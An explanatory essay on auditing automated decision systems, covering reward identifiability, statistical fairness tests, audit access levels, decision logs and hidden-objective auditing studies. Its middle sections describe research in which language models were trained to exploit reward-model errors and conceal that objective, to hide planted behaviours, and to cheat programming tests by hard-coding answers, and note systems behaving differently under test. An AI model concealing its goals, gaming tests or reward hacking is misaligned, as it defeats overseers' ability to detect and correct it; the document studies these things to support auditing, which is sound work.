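Even infinite data may not settle what a system was trying to bring about. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what an observer could learn from such data. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

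The set of reward functions that fit an agent's behavior depends on what the observer sees. If she sees only an optimal policy, she can't rule out any reward function that makes the same actions best. She can rule out more if the agent sometimes errs, and does so less often when the mistake would lose more reward, because she can then infer from the frequency of each mistake how much worse that action is. Skalse and colleagues prove that even with such an agent, she can't detect potential-based shaping or one other change to the rewards.

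The other change, called *redistribution*, can occur when the reward depends on what happens after an action. It moves reward between the possible results while keeping the average the same, so even someone who can read all of an agent's values cannot detect it. Suppose half of all claimants reply to a letter. One reward function gives 10 points for a reply and none for silence, and another does the reverse. Sending a letter is worth 5 on average under both. If telephoning is worth 4, both agents will always write, although one is rewarded for replies and the other for silence.

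Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity is harmless if every remaining candidate function gives the same answer to the question being asked. Someone who only wants to reproduce the agent's behaviour in the same environment can usually use any of them. An auditor who wants to know the agent's aim can't, and neither can anyone who needs to predict what it will do after conditions change. If the office introduces text-message reminders and nine in ten claimants now reply, the letter is worth 9 under the first function and 1 under the second. An agent with the first function would keep writing, but one with the second would do better to telephone. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, the old data may place no limit on that action's average reward.

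### A bad aim or a bad judgement

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its reward function to its actions, which she usually doesn't when the agent is a person. Suppose a caseworker sends most of the claims from one district to review. He may want to recover as much money as possible and overestimate the number of errors there. Or he may estimate correctly and want to make life difficult for the people who live there. His choices could be identical in both cases, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know which it is.

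Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly is looking for a pair that satisfies

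$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. This holds because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Several absurd pairs fit the caseworker's choices perfectly. He might have no preferences and choose by fixed habit. He might want only to make exactly the choices he makes, and be good at getting what he wants. Or he might hate exactly those choices and always pick the option he likes least. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this ambiguity is worse than the harmless kind that comes from rescaling, and watching the agent in more environments need not remove it.

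Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the caseworker's aim. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. The absurd pairs need little more than a program for the caseworker's choices, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both parts of a sensible pair also adds very little to its program, and gives an explanation with the opposite aim.

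This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is less secure than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and they describe the supporting results as semi-formal. A critic could also reply that the sensible account, however complicated, may be the shortest program that produces the behaviour. But even if the critic is right, an auditor has no practical way to find the shortest program for a caseworker. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, which she cannot derive from the observations. An auditor would look for other evidence, such as the caseworker's emails or his reaction when shown the district's real error rate.

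The assumptions used to infer preferences from behaviour can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any such method needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that no simple model describes people accurately.

Even with a correct model, logged behaviour may not show what a system was trying to bring about. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider agents whose preferences can shift as time passes. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. The agent divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away. Before joining, the agent values the whole plan at $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$ and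 going home at 0, so it joins. Once it has joined, it values exercising at $-16 + 15 = -1$, so it goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents that discount in such ways, behaviour does not contain enough information about the rewards to identify the correct optimal policy.

### Systems whose designers wrote both parts

Much of this ambiguity disappears for the benefits office's software because its designers wrote both the utility function and the planner, which takes the option with the higher score. Once the auditor has confirmed that the software ran this code, she does not need to infer either part from behaviour. For example, she can rule out a planner that picks the lower score by reading the line that compares them.

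She can also work out the weights if the supplier has withheld them but she knows the form of the function. The software reviews a claim when $p(B + w)$ is greater than $c + w$. She submits test claims, reads the model's estimate of $p$ for each, and finds that the software starts to choose a review at $p = 2/11$ when $B$ is 1,000, and at $p = 1/18$ when $B$ is 3,500. This gives her two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is $c = w = 100$.

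*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) extends this advantage to systems that plan several steps ahead. It turns the calculation that produces a policy into a causal model whose variables are the rewards, the probabilities of moving between states and the resulting values. A program then searches for the variables that made the agent choose one action over another by checking which changes would have altered the choice. An auditor could check separately whether a reward or a prediction was responsible. The method is exact for problems with a fixed maximum number of steps, but others may require approximations.

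How far this reply goes depends on the kind of system:

| System | What the designers wrote | What the auditor still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The whole policy, usually without a utility function | The purpose of the rules |
| Utility function with a written planner | The objective and the way the software maximises it | The origin of the weights and of any learned probabilities |
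| Trained scoring model | The training target and the threshold | What the learned score responds to |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | The reward function and the training procedure | What the learned policy pursues, especially in new situations |
| Language-model agent | Its instructions and some of its training objectives | Most of what it pursues in a particular case |

For the last two systems in the table, a written reward function is evidence of what the developers rewarded, but training may have produced a policy that pursues something else. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) makes this point about language models. Two reward functions may lead to identical outputs during training but very different behaviour when the inputs change. The paper recommends describing all the reward functions that fit the observations, so that developers can bound the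 probability of harmful actions.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a language model's reward from its outputs, using a model whose true reward they knew. They had trained it to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They compared its outputs with those of the original model and calculated how probable different reward functions were, given that the trained model's text should usually score higher. They processed the comparisons in batches and expected the range of plausible functions to narrow after each one. A wider range would have signalled conflicting evidence or a wrong assumption. They then trained the original model again with the inferred reward, and toxicity fell by about as much as it had with the true one.

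The test was fairly easy. The model wrote continuations of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and Bou and colleagues considered only reward functions that were weighted sums of a fixed set of text features. The narrowing therefore shows agreement among functions of this kind, and a different kind of reward function could still fit the same outputs. They could also check their answer against the true reward. An auditor of a commercial model, which has usually been trained in several stages with different objectives, would have no true reward to check against.

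## What does testing a system's behaviour reveal, and can it uncover a hidden goal?

An auditor who has neither the objective nor the code can still test a system's behaviour by collecting its past decisions or submitting her own cases, then comparing the results. Many investigators have no other option. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic papers along with audits by journalists, regulators and consultants, and noted that auditors who have no contract with the company they examine typically struggle to get the information they need.

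### From a standard to a test

In a behavioural audit, the auditor chooses a standard, collects or constructs cases, compares the outcomes, and tests whether chance could explain any difference.

According to Birhane and colleagues, a standard can be as vague as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. That rule comes from American employment practice, and it treats a hiring method as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write a standard as a function $g$ of the system $f$, which complies if $g(f)$ is zero or less. A standard of equal selection rates for two groups looks like this:

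$$g(f) = |r_1 - r_2| - \eta$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates at which the system selects members of each group, and $\eta$ is the largest difference the standard allows.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the benefits office's software flags claimants born abroad for review more often than other claimants. She draws 1,000 past claims at random from each group. The software flagged 120 claims (12%) from people born abroad and 90 (9%) from the others. If the true rates were equal, the best estimate of the shared rate would be 10.5%, the average of the two. She uses it to work out how much the difference would typically vary from sample to sample, and divides the observed difference by that amount:

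$$z = \frac{0.12 - 0.09}{\sqrt{0.105 \times 0.895 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx \frac{0.03}{0.0137} \approx 2.2$$

If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear in about 3 of every 100 such pairs of samples. That is below the usual threshold of 5 in 100, so the auditor concludes that chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the difference is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

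With only 200 claims from each group and the same percentages, $z$ would be about 1.0, and she couldn't have ruled out chance. She also couldn't have concluded that the software flags both groups equally often, because samples of 200 are too small to detect a difference of this size reliably.

The starting assumption of such a test, which Cen and Alur compare to a legal presumption, can decide the result. Suppose the standard allows a difference of 2 percentage points, and the observed difference is 3. If the auditor presumes that the office complies, she needs evidence that the true difference is greater than 2 points. The observed difference is only 1 point over the limit, which gives a $z$ of about 0.7, so the office passes. If she presumes that the office does not comply, it has to show that the true difference is within the limit. It can't do that when the observed difference is above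 the limit, so it fails.

Legislators can easily overlook the choice of presumption. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should presume compliance or non-compliance, and that a significant result can only reject a presumption, never confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer with a fair tool may never produce a significant result, however much data it supplies, and one with a biased tool has a reason to release as little data as possible.

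The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The four-fifths rule compares the rates at which groups receive a favourable outcome, which here is payment without a review. The office pays 88% of the first group and 91% of the second without a review, a ratio of 0.97, which passes easily. If the auditor instead compared how often the software flags each group, the second group's rate would be three-quarters of the first's, and the system would appear to fail. An auditor who is free to choose the measure after seeing the data could report either result.

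Repeated testing creates a similar problem. If the auditor makes twenty independent comparisons between groups that don't differ, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%. She should decide in advance which comparisons to make, or demand stronger evidence from each.

### Three explanations for the same difference

The $z$ of 2.2 is evidence that the software flags the two groups at different rates. At least three explanations would fit this result:

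- The model may receive the claimant's place of birth and give a higher score to people born abroad.
- It may not receive the place of birth but use a proxy, such as a short employment record in the country.
- Claims from people born abroad may contain more errors, perhaps because the office prints its forms in only one language, and the model may detect errors equally well in both groups.

These explanations can also be true together. With a larger sample of the same kind, such as 100,000 claims from each group, the auditor could measure the difference very precisely but still not identify its source.

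To test the third explanation, she needs the true error rate in each group. The office knows the rates only for claims that somebody checked, so she could ask caseworkers to check a random sample from each group, regardless of the software's scores. If they found errors in 8% of the claims in both groups, a real difference in error rates would no longer be a plausible explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a similar independent measure, the patients' actual health, to find the fault in the hospital algorithm.

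Even if caseworkers found errors in 12% of one group's claims and 9% of the other's, matching the flag rates, the model could still be treating the groups differently. It could reach the same totals by flagging people born abroad more readily and missing errors among everyone else. To check, the auditor would have to see whether, among people whose claims were correct, the model had flagged those born abroad more often. That comparison would still not show whether the model used place of birth or a proxy for it.

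### Changing one input at a time

An auditor who can submit her own cases can find out more. She takes a real claim, changes only the place of birth, and submits both versions. The experiment with invented CVs used the same method, but it is much more reliable with software. An employer who receives the same CV twice may remember it, or be in a different mood. A fixed scoring model always returns the same score for the same input, so a single changed score proves that place of birth affected that case. Cen and Alur add that staff who know about an audit can misreport their preferences, and that software is easy to query repeatedly.

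The method also helps with individual complaints. If the software stops flagging a woman's claim when the auditor reduces her recorded savings by 500, the auditor has found that the savings figure made a difference in her case. A comparison of group rates cannot establish why the software flagged her in particular.

If the auditor swaps the place of birth in all 2,000 claims and no flag changes, the model's use of that field does not explain the difference between 12% and 9%. But a proxy for place of birth still might, and changing one input at a time is a poor way to find the proxy when several inputs are correlated.

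One reason is that inputs can substitute for each other. Suppose most people born abroad live in the north of the city, and the model has learned to flag a claim if either the postcode or the doctor's surgery is in the north. The auditor tries all four combinations for one claim:

| Postcode | Surgery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North | North | Flagged |
| South | North | Flagged |
| North | South | Flagged |
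| South | South | Not flagged |

If she starts with a claim from the north and changes only the postcode, the result stays the same. It also stays the same if she restores the postcode and changes only the surgery. She might conclude that location doesn't matter, although location alone determines the result. She would have to change both inputs together to discover this. With thirty inputs there are 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations, so she needs some idea of which inputs to change together.

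Changing a single detail can also produce a claim that could hardly exist. If she changes the number of children from none to four but leaves the one-bedroom flat and the absence of child benefit, the model's training data probably contained nothing similar. A higher score might be due to the children or to the strange combination.

Changing the correlated inputs along with the place of birth would make the case more realistic, but the auditor then has to decide how the claim would differ if the same woman had been born elsewhere. Her address and employment record might be different, and perhaps her income. These are assumptions about society, and the auditor cannot test them by querying the model. Changing only the place of birth measures the model's direct use of that trait, while changing everything associated with it also includes the effect of proxies.

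### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. *Grey-box access* falls between black-box and white-box access and provides limited internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. *Outside-the-box access* covers material about the system's development and use, including training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

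They give several reasons why queries alone are too weak. The number of possible inputs is far too large to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant and can miss rare failures. Auditors also can't test a component separately, for example to find out whether a model is safe or a filter is merely blocking its worst answers. A developer who knows the tests can also change the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The benefits office's supplier could set a slightly higher threshold for people born abroad so that both groups had a flag rate of 10%. The software would then pass the test of equal rates, although the model still relied on the same proxy.

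Cen and Alur are more favourable to black-box access, though they claim only that it is the minimum an auditor should have. They argue that queries test the actual system, whereas the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so neither shows conclusively how the final model behaves. Queries also reveal fewer trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same tests on products from several suppliers. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors cannot design a new procedure for every system.

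The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The access an auditor needs depends largely on what the standard requires. For New York's law, which concerns selection rates, Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access and a realistic set of test cases. But they accept that black-box tests cannot reveal developers' intentions, which American law often takes into account. An auditor who has to establish intent, or who wants to know how the model reached its results, needs documents or access to the model's internals.

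The rest of the disagreement is about cost and secrecy. Casper and colleagues reply that developers could give auditors deeper access through controlled interfaces, secure research rooms and legal duties like those in other audited industries. They also report that Google, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

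A system may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so even an accurate record of the test can be misleading.

### When training produces a different aim

So far, the auditor has looked for factors that influence a decision. When a system takes many actions, she may also want to know what goal it pursues. She may not be able to learn this even from a complete record of the training objective, because a trained system can depart from its designers' aim in two ways.

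In *reward hacking*, a system does well on its objective as written but produces results its designers did not want. This happens because the objective is a proxy for something harder to measure, and training favours whatever raises the proxy. Facebook's News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see, is an example. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 one of its objectives gave "reactions", such as the angry-face emoji, five times the weight of "likes". This unintentionally amplified emotional content, and the company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the objective might have prompted the company to reconsider the weights.

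In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system trained on a correct objective learns to pursue a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training. The error goes unnoticed until the two goals require different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with the video game CoinRun, in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward function was correct, but the agent had learned to go to where the coin had been during training.

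Both goals earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour the intended one. The same ambiguity makes it hard to infer a reward function from behaviour.

An auditor can look for a hidden goal by creating conditions in which the possible goals would lead to different actions. This was easy with the coin because the researchers knew where to move it. A language model has far more possible goals, and the auditor may not think of the right one.

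### Four teams and a model with a planted goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can discover a goal they haven't thought of. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, started with the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, planted such a goal in it and asked four teams to investigate.

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores the first model's answers by imitating human ratings. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a recipe a higher score if it contains chocolate, even when chocolate is out of place, or giving an answer a lower score if it recommends seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a language model on invented articles, memos and abstracts that described these errors, then rewarded it for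 exploiting 47 of them.

The resulting model also exploited the other five, although it had never received a reward for doing so. It even exploited new errors that the researchers described in news articles in a prompt. Forty-seven separate habits would not explain this, so Marks and colleagues concluded that the model had a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly. They use "objective" to mean something a model consistently acts as if it were pursuing, including in situations it did not meet in training. At first the model sometimes described this objective when asked about its behaviour, so they also trained it not to.

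The teams knew nothing about the training. They had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to the supposed errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | How it examined the model | Training data | Found the objective | Researcher-hours |
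|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internals | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Internals and queries | Yes | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Queries only | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | No | No | More than 70 |

The hours for the successful teams count the time until they found the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Team 1 used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many "features", each tending to respond to a particular kind of content. One researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours and inspected the most active features. One feature responded to text about the errors of reward models, and the training texts that activated it included the invented documents.

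Team 3 had access to the model's internals but didn't use them. The team wrote the beginning of an answer in which the model appeared to remind itself not to mention something, then let the model continue. In hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study that Marks and colleagues had invented. The team planned to search the training data for these terms but found the relevant documents slightly earlier through an accident of the set-up, because the model that wrote them had reused a fictional person's name that the team had seen elsewhere in the data.

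Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their common cause. Its members came close at times, such as when they noticed that the model rated its own tendency to flatter at 8.5 out of 10. But they could not rule out that developers had trained each odd habit directly. The training data would have helped them do so, since much of it looked like normal conversation and did not contain examples of all the habits.

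The results support giving auditors more than query access, but the support is stronger for access to training data than for access to internals. Team 3 succeeded with queries and training data. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning, which did not use the audited model, could find the documents when given the same sentence Team 1 had used. Inspecting features still had some advantage because it also worked when given examples of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, while the search usually failed on such examples.

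Team 4's failure also doesn't prove that queries could never have been enough. Anyone who asked the model about the Oxford study could get it to list all 52 errors, but Team 4 did not know to ask about it. The comparison between teams is also weak evidence by itself, because there were only four teams, they differed in size and experience, and only Team 4 was made up entirely of people from outside Anthropic.

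Later work has found clues to planted objectives with other kinds of access. *Diff Mining* (2026) applied a grey-box method to this auditing game, comparing the scores that models give to possible next words. The words it picked out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the 52 errors. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used white-box access to two models, in each of which the researchers had planted three objectives, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. They found internal activity associated with each objective, and when they suppressed it strongly enough, the planted behaviour disappeared from the answers. An auditor can't get this kind of causal evidence by reading training documents, but the researchers knew which objectives they had planted.

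Asking a model whether it has a hidden goal is a poor substitute for these methods. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary version of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, with no planted goal. The model gave false confessions on four of them, including that it had a hidden objective. If a model without a hidden goal can answer yes, and one trained to conceal its goal usually answers no, neither answer is good evidence of whether the model has one.

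### Automated investigators

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore developed language-model agents to conduct audits, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Its investigator agent could converse with the target model, search the training data and inspect internal features. In the game from Marks and colleagues, it found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

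These rates matter when an agent finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and assumes that the agent never reports a goal that isn't there. If a goal is present, a single run misses it 87% of the time. After one unsuccessful run, the probability of a hidden goal is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.87}{0.5 \times 0.87 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

The search has barely changed her opinion. With the combined method, which misses the goal 58% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.37. These rates come from a single game, which Anthropic also used while developing the agents, so they may be too optimistic for other models.

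Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a broader test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour using either sample conversations that displayed it or documents that described it, then trained the model not to reveal it, using one of two methods.

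An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied fragments of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format.

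Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not make the agents more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for this. First, agents often neglected the tools. They never used a simple form of text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Second, tools could distract them. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Third, agents sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from the right evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, the internal features pointed to programming competitions, yet the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

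An auditor who buys such a tool should therefore ask how often investigators reach the right answer with it, not just how often its output contains a clue. The investigator's instructions may also matter, because *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated auditors' results can depend on the context they receive.

On average, the agent did better with the best black-box tools than with any white-box tool. This suggests that deeper access doesn't always lead to a better audit, though the result covers only this agent and the tools it had. The agents also had an easier task than the four human teams, because they had to name what a model tended to do, while the teams had to find the common cause of many behaviours. An agent could succeed by reporting that a model flatters people, without establishing whether it did so to win approval, to keep users talking or from habit.

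### Planted goals and natural ones

Researchers need planted goals to check an auditor's answer, but these are probably easier to find in some ways than natural ones. Marks and colleagues expect that a model's real objectives usually arise from a mixture of training data and may never be stated in it. In their experiment, invented documents described the supposed errors directly, and several appeared in a row, so anyone who found one also found others. They think keyword searches are unlikely to be useful with real pretraining data. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted their behaviours through narrow additional training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity.

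In other ways, planted goals may be harder to find than goals that arise by accident. Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its objective, and they acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. A model with an accidental goal might reveal it in ordinary answers, and might describe it when asked.

How a goal is planted also affects the results. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against disclosure. It was 22.2% for models trained on sample conversations with the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of these conditions is closest to future models. An auditor can therefore use these success rates to compare tools on the same models, but not as the chance of finding a goal that arose naturally.

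A real auditor also doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The teams in the game were told to look for the root cause of an odd behaviour, and the researchers could tell them whether they had found it. If the benefits office uses a language-model agent from a supplier who provides only query access, its auditor is in much the same position as Team 4, except that nobody can tell her whether her findings are right. The training data would help her most, but a supplier who built the agent on another company's model may not have it.

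## What does a decision log record, and what does it leave out?

Behavioural tests examine a system as it runs during the audit. But a claimant who asks why the office held up her payment last March is asking about one past decision, and the supplier may have replaced the model since then. To answer her, an auditor relies on the decision log, and can answer only the questions that its fields cover.

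### One entry, field by field

A good log entry for the decision to review claim B might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry for claim B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Income, savings, rent and household when the software ran | What information did the software have? |
| Data source | Claim form and payroll register, with dates | Where did each item come from? |
| Model version | 4.2 | Which model made the estimate? |
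| Score and its terms | 160, from a 0.1 chance of recovering 3,500 | How did the software rate a review? |
| Threshold | Review claims above 0, highest first | What score was enough? |
| Outcome | Sent to review | What did the system do? |
| Human change | None | Did anyone overrule it, and who? |
| Reason code | "Large sum at stake" | How did the office classify the reason? |

A decision log has to record the inputs as the software received them, because somebody may correct the data later. Suppose a program refused a man housing benefit after matching him to another man's wages. If the office fixed the mistake and kept only the corrected income, the log would show a refusal for someone below the income limit, and an auditor might blame the rule. If the log also kept the original figure and its source, the auditor could trace the refusal to the payroll register.

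Even a complete entry for claim B does not fully explain why the software chose it over claim A. The auditor also needs the entries for the other waiting claims and the number of reviews staff could manage that day.

If the log's field for human changes is marked "None", a caseworker may have studied the file and agreed with the software, or he may have clicked past it. Recorded changes are also ambiguous. Solozobov (2026) accepts in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that nobody can tell from the record alone whether an override was a real judgement or a formality.

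Many organisations have no single entry like this. The model's software logs the score, a separate rules program logs the threshold, and the case-management system logs what the caseworker did, perhaps in different formats and for different lengths of time. Solozobov calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem" in another paper, *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026). He looked at more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that joined all the layers. One standard records the history of data by linking people, activities and files, but a study he quotes found that it has no specific classes for the motives behind an action.

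Solozobov's own proposal is a single record for each decision, covering the context, the logic applied, the other systems involved, indicators of the decision's quality, human overrides and the time. To limit the cost, an organisation would keep a brief record of every decision and a full one only when the stakes are high. Solozobov assessed the design on paper, using published performance figures for other logging systems, so it is not yet clear how well it works in a real office. He claims the record is enough to reconstruct what caused a decision when the system follows fixed rules. For a purely learned model, he claims only that it covers who authorised the model's use and under what conditions, not how the model reached its output.

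### Running the decision again

If the office has kept the model as well as the inputs, the auditor can *replay* the decision. She loads version 4.2, enters the stored inputs, and checks whether claim B scores 160 again. If it doesn't, something missing from the log affected the decision, or somebody has altered the record.

After a successful replay, the auditor can test what would have changed the result. If she lowers the recoverable sum from 3,500 to 3,000, claim B's score falls to 110, below claim A's 130, and the software picks claim A. This test has the same limits as changing one input in a behavioural test, but it uses the version of the software that made the decision and the data it had at the time.

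Several common practices make replay impossible or unreliable:

- **Updated models.** Firms may retrain a model without keeping the old version, as Kleinberg and colleagues warned.
- **Missing data.** Some formats store only a *hash* of the inputs, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data change. An auditor can use it to check that a copy of the inputs is genuine, but she can't recover the inputs from it.
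- **Outside services.** If the software looked up a claimant in the payroll register, a new query returns today's entry. The office has to store the answer it received.
- **Randomness.** Some systems make random choices when they prepare data or generate text. Storing the starting number, or *seed*, of the random-number generator helps, but Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that it may not be enough for language models. Their output can also depend on which other requests the computer happens to process in the same batch.

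A perfect replay doesn't show whether the decision was a good one. In Solozobov's example, a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. A replay would give 0.72 again, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the model should have scored the payment higher and whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for payments of that kind. According to Solozobov, many logs hold enough information to repeat a decision but too little to judge whether the process behind it was appropriate.

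### When the system takes many steps

An agent's log has to cover a series of actions, such as searching a register, reading a file and changing an award. This makes replay more difficult, because changing one step can change any later step.

Mahale uses an artificial chain of four steps to demonstrate the problem. A retrieval returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later tool call copies that result nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The final outcome is the average of these two values. The other two steps have no effect. In the run under investigation, the retrieval and the tool call both gave 1, so the outcome was 1.

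To measure how much a step mattered, the investigator repeats it many times and compares the average outcome with the original. She can let the later steps make new random choices, or hold them to the random draws of the original run:

| Step | Average change with new random choices | Average change with the original draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
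| 3. No effect | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If an investigator reruns the useless first step with new random choices, the retrieval also runs again, so the two steps appear to matter equally. The investigator can tell the two steps apart if the log contains the original random choices.

Even then, a result of zero doesn't prove that a step was harmless. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. Changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 then changes the tool call from 0 to 1, and the average stays at 0.5. The retrieval affects the outcome in two ways that cancel out. A step that always gives the same output for the same input also gets a zero, however important it was, because repeating it changes nothing. Mahale therefore recommends recording the random draws and checking how often a repeated step comes out differently.

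He also found that two reasonable ways of locating the cause usually disagree. Picking the last step at which the outcome was still open gave the tool call in all 60 test runs. Picking the step whose own action made the most difference gave the retrieval in 52 of them. A supplier that names the responsible step should say which method it used. These results come from a small invented chain. Mahale planned an experiment on a working system but had no suitable one to test.

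In practice, agents may hand tasks to other agents run by other companies, which scatters the evidence and makes it less clear who is responsible. When Solozobov applied his six groups of fields to different kinds of system, he judged that an organisation could fully complete five of the six groups for fixed rules and none for agents. The basic principles for managing agents now include auditability and traceable identity (the ability to tie each action to a particular agent), but methods for systems with many agents are still at an early stage.

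Designers disagree about whether an agent's record should include its reasoning. Solozobov describes a format that records who acted, what they acted on, which version of the rules applied, and whether the system permitted the action. The format deliberately omits the agent's reasoning, so an auditor can check whether an action was permitted but can't learn its purpose from the record.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record that includes the claim the agent relied on, the kind of reasoning the claim needed, the evidence, the tests, what is still missing and a verdict. Its central rule is "no durable state change without a TRACE record", so an agent would have to write one before saving a memory or approving a plan. In the paper's example, a flood-rescue system predicts that a route will succeed, but its own reliability scores are poor. It postpones the decision, sends a drone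 to look, adds the correction without deleting the original claim, and approves a different route.

An auditor would find such a record very useful if it were accurate. Chang and Chang present the rescue as an illustration, not an experimental result, and compare TRACE to a flight recorder, which helps investigators but does not fly the aircraft. The rule guarantees only that a record exists before the action. The reasoning in the record may not have produced the action, which is a particular concern when a language model writes the reasons.

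### Records of the whole process

An auditor could replay claim B perfectly and still not know why the office set the weight on delay at 100. The office made that choice before the claim came in, so the entry doesn't record it. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) therefore want organisations to keep records from the first idea for a system to the effects of its decisions. They call a process *reviewable* if its records let someone assess the whole process as well as a single decision.

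They divide the process into four stages. The examples in the last column apply them to the benefits office:

| Stage | Steps | Examples of useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement | Minutes on the purpose of the software, the contract, who approved a weight of 100 |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Which past claims the supplier used, and why caseworkers had checked them |
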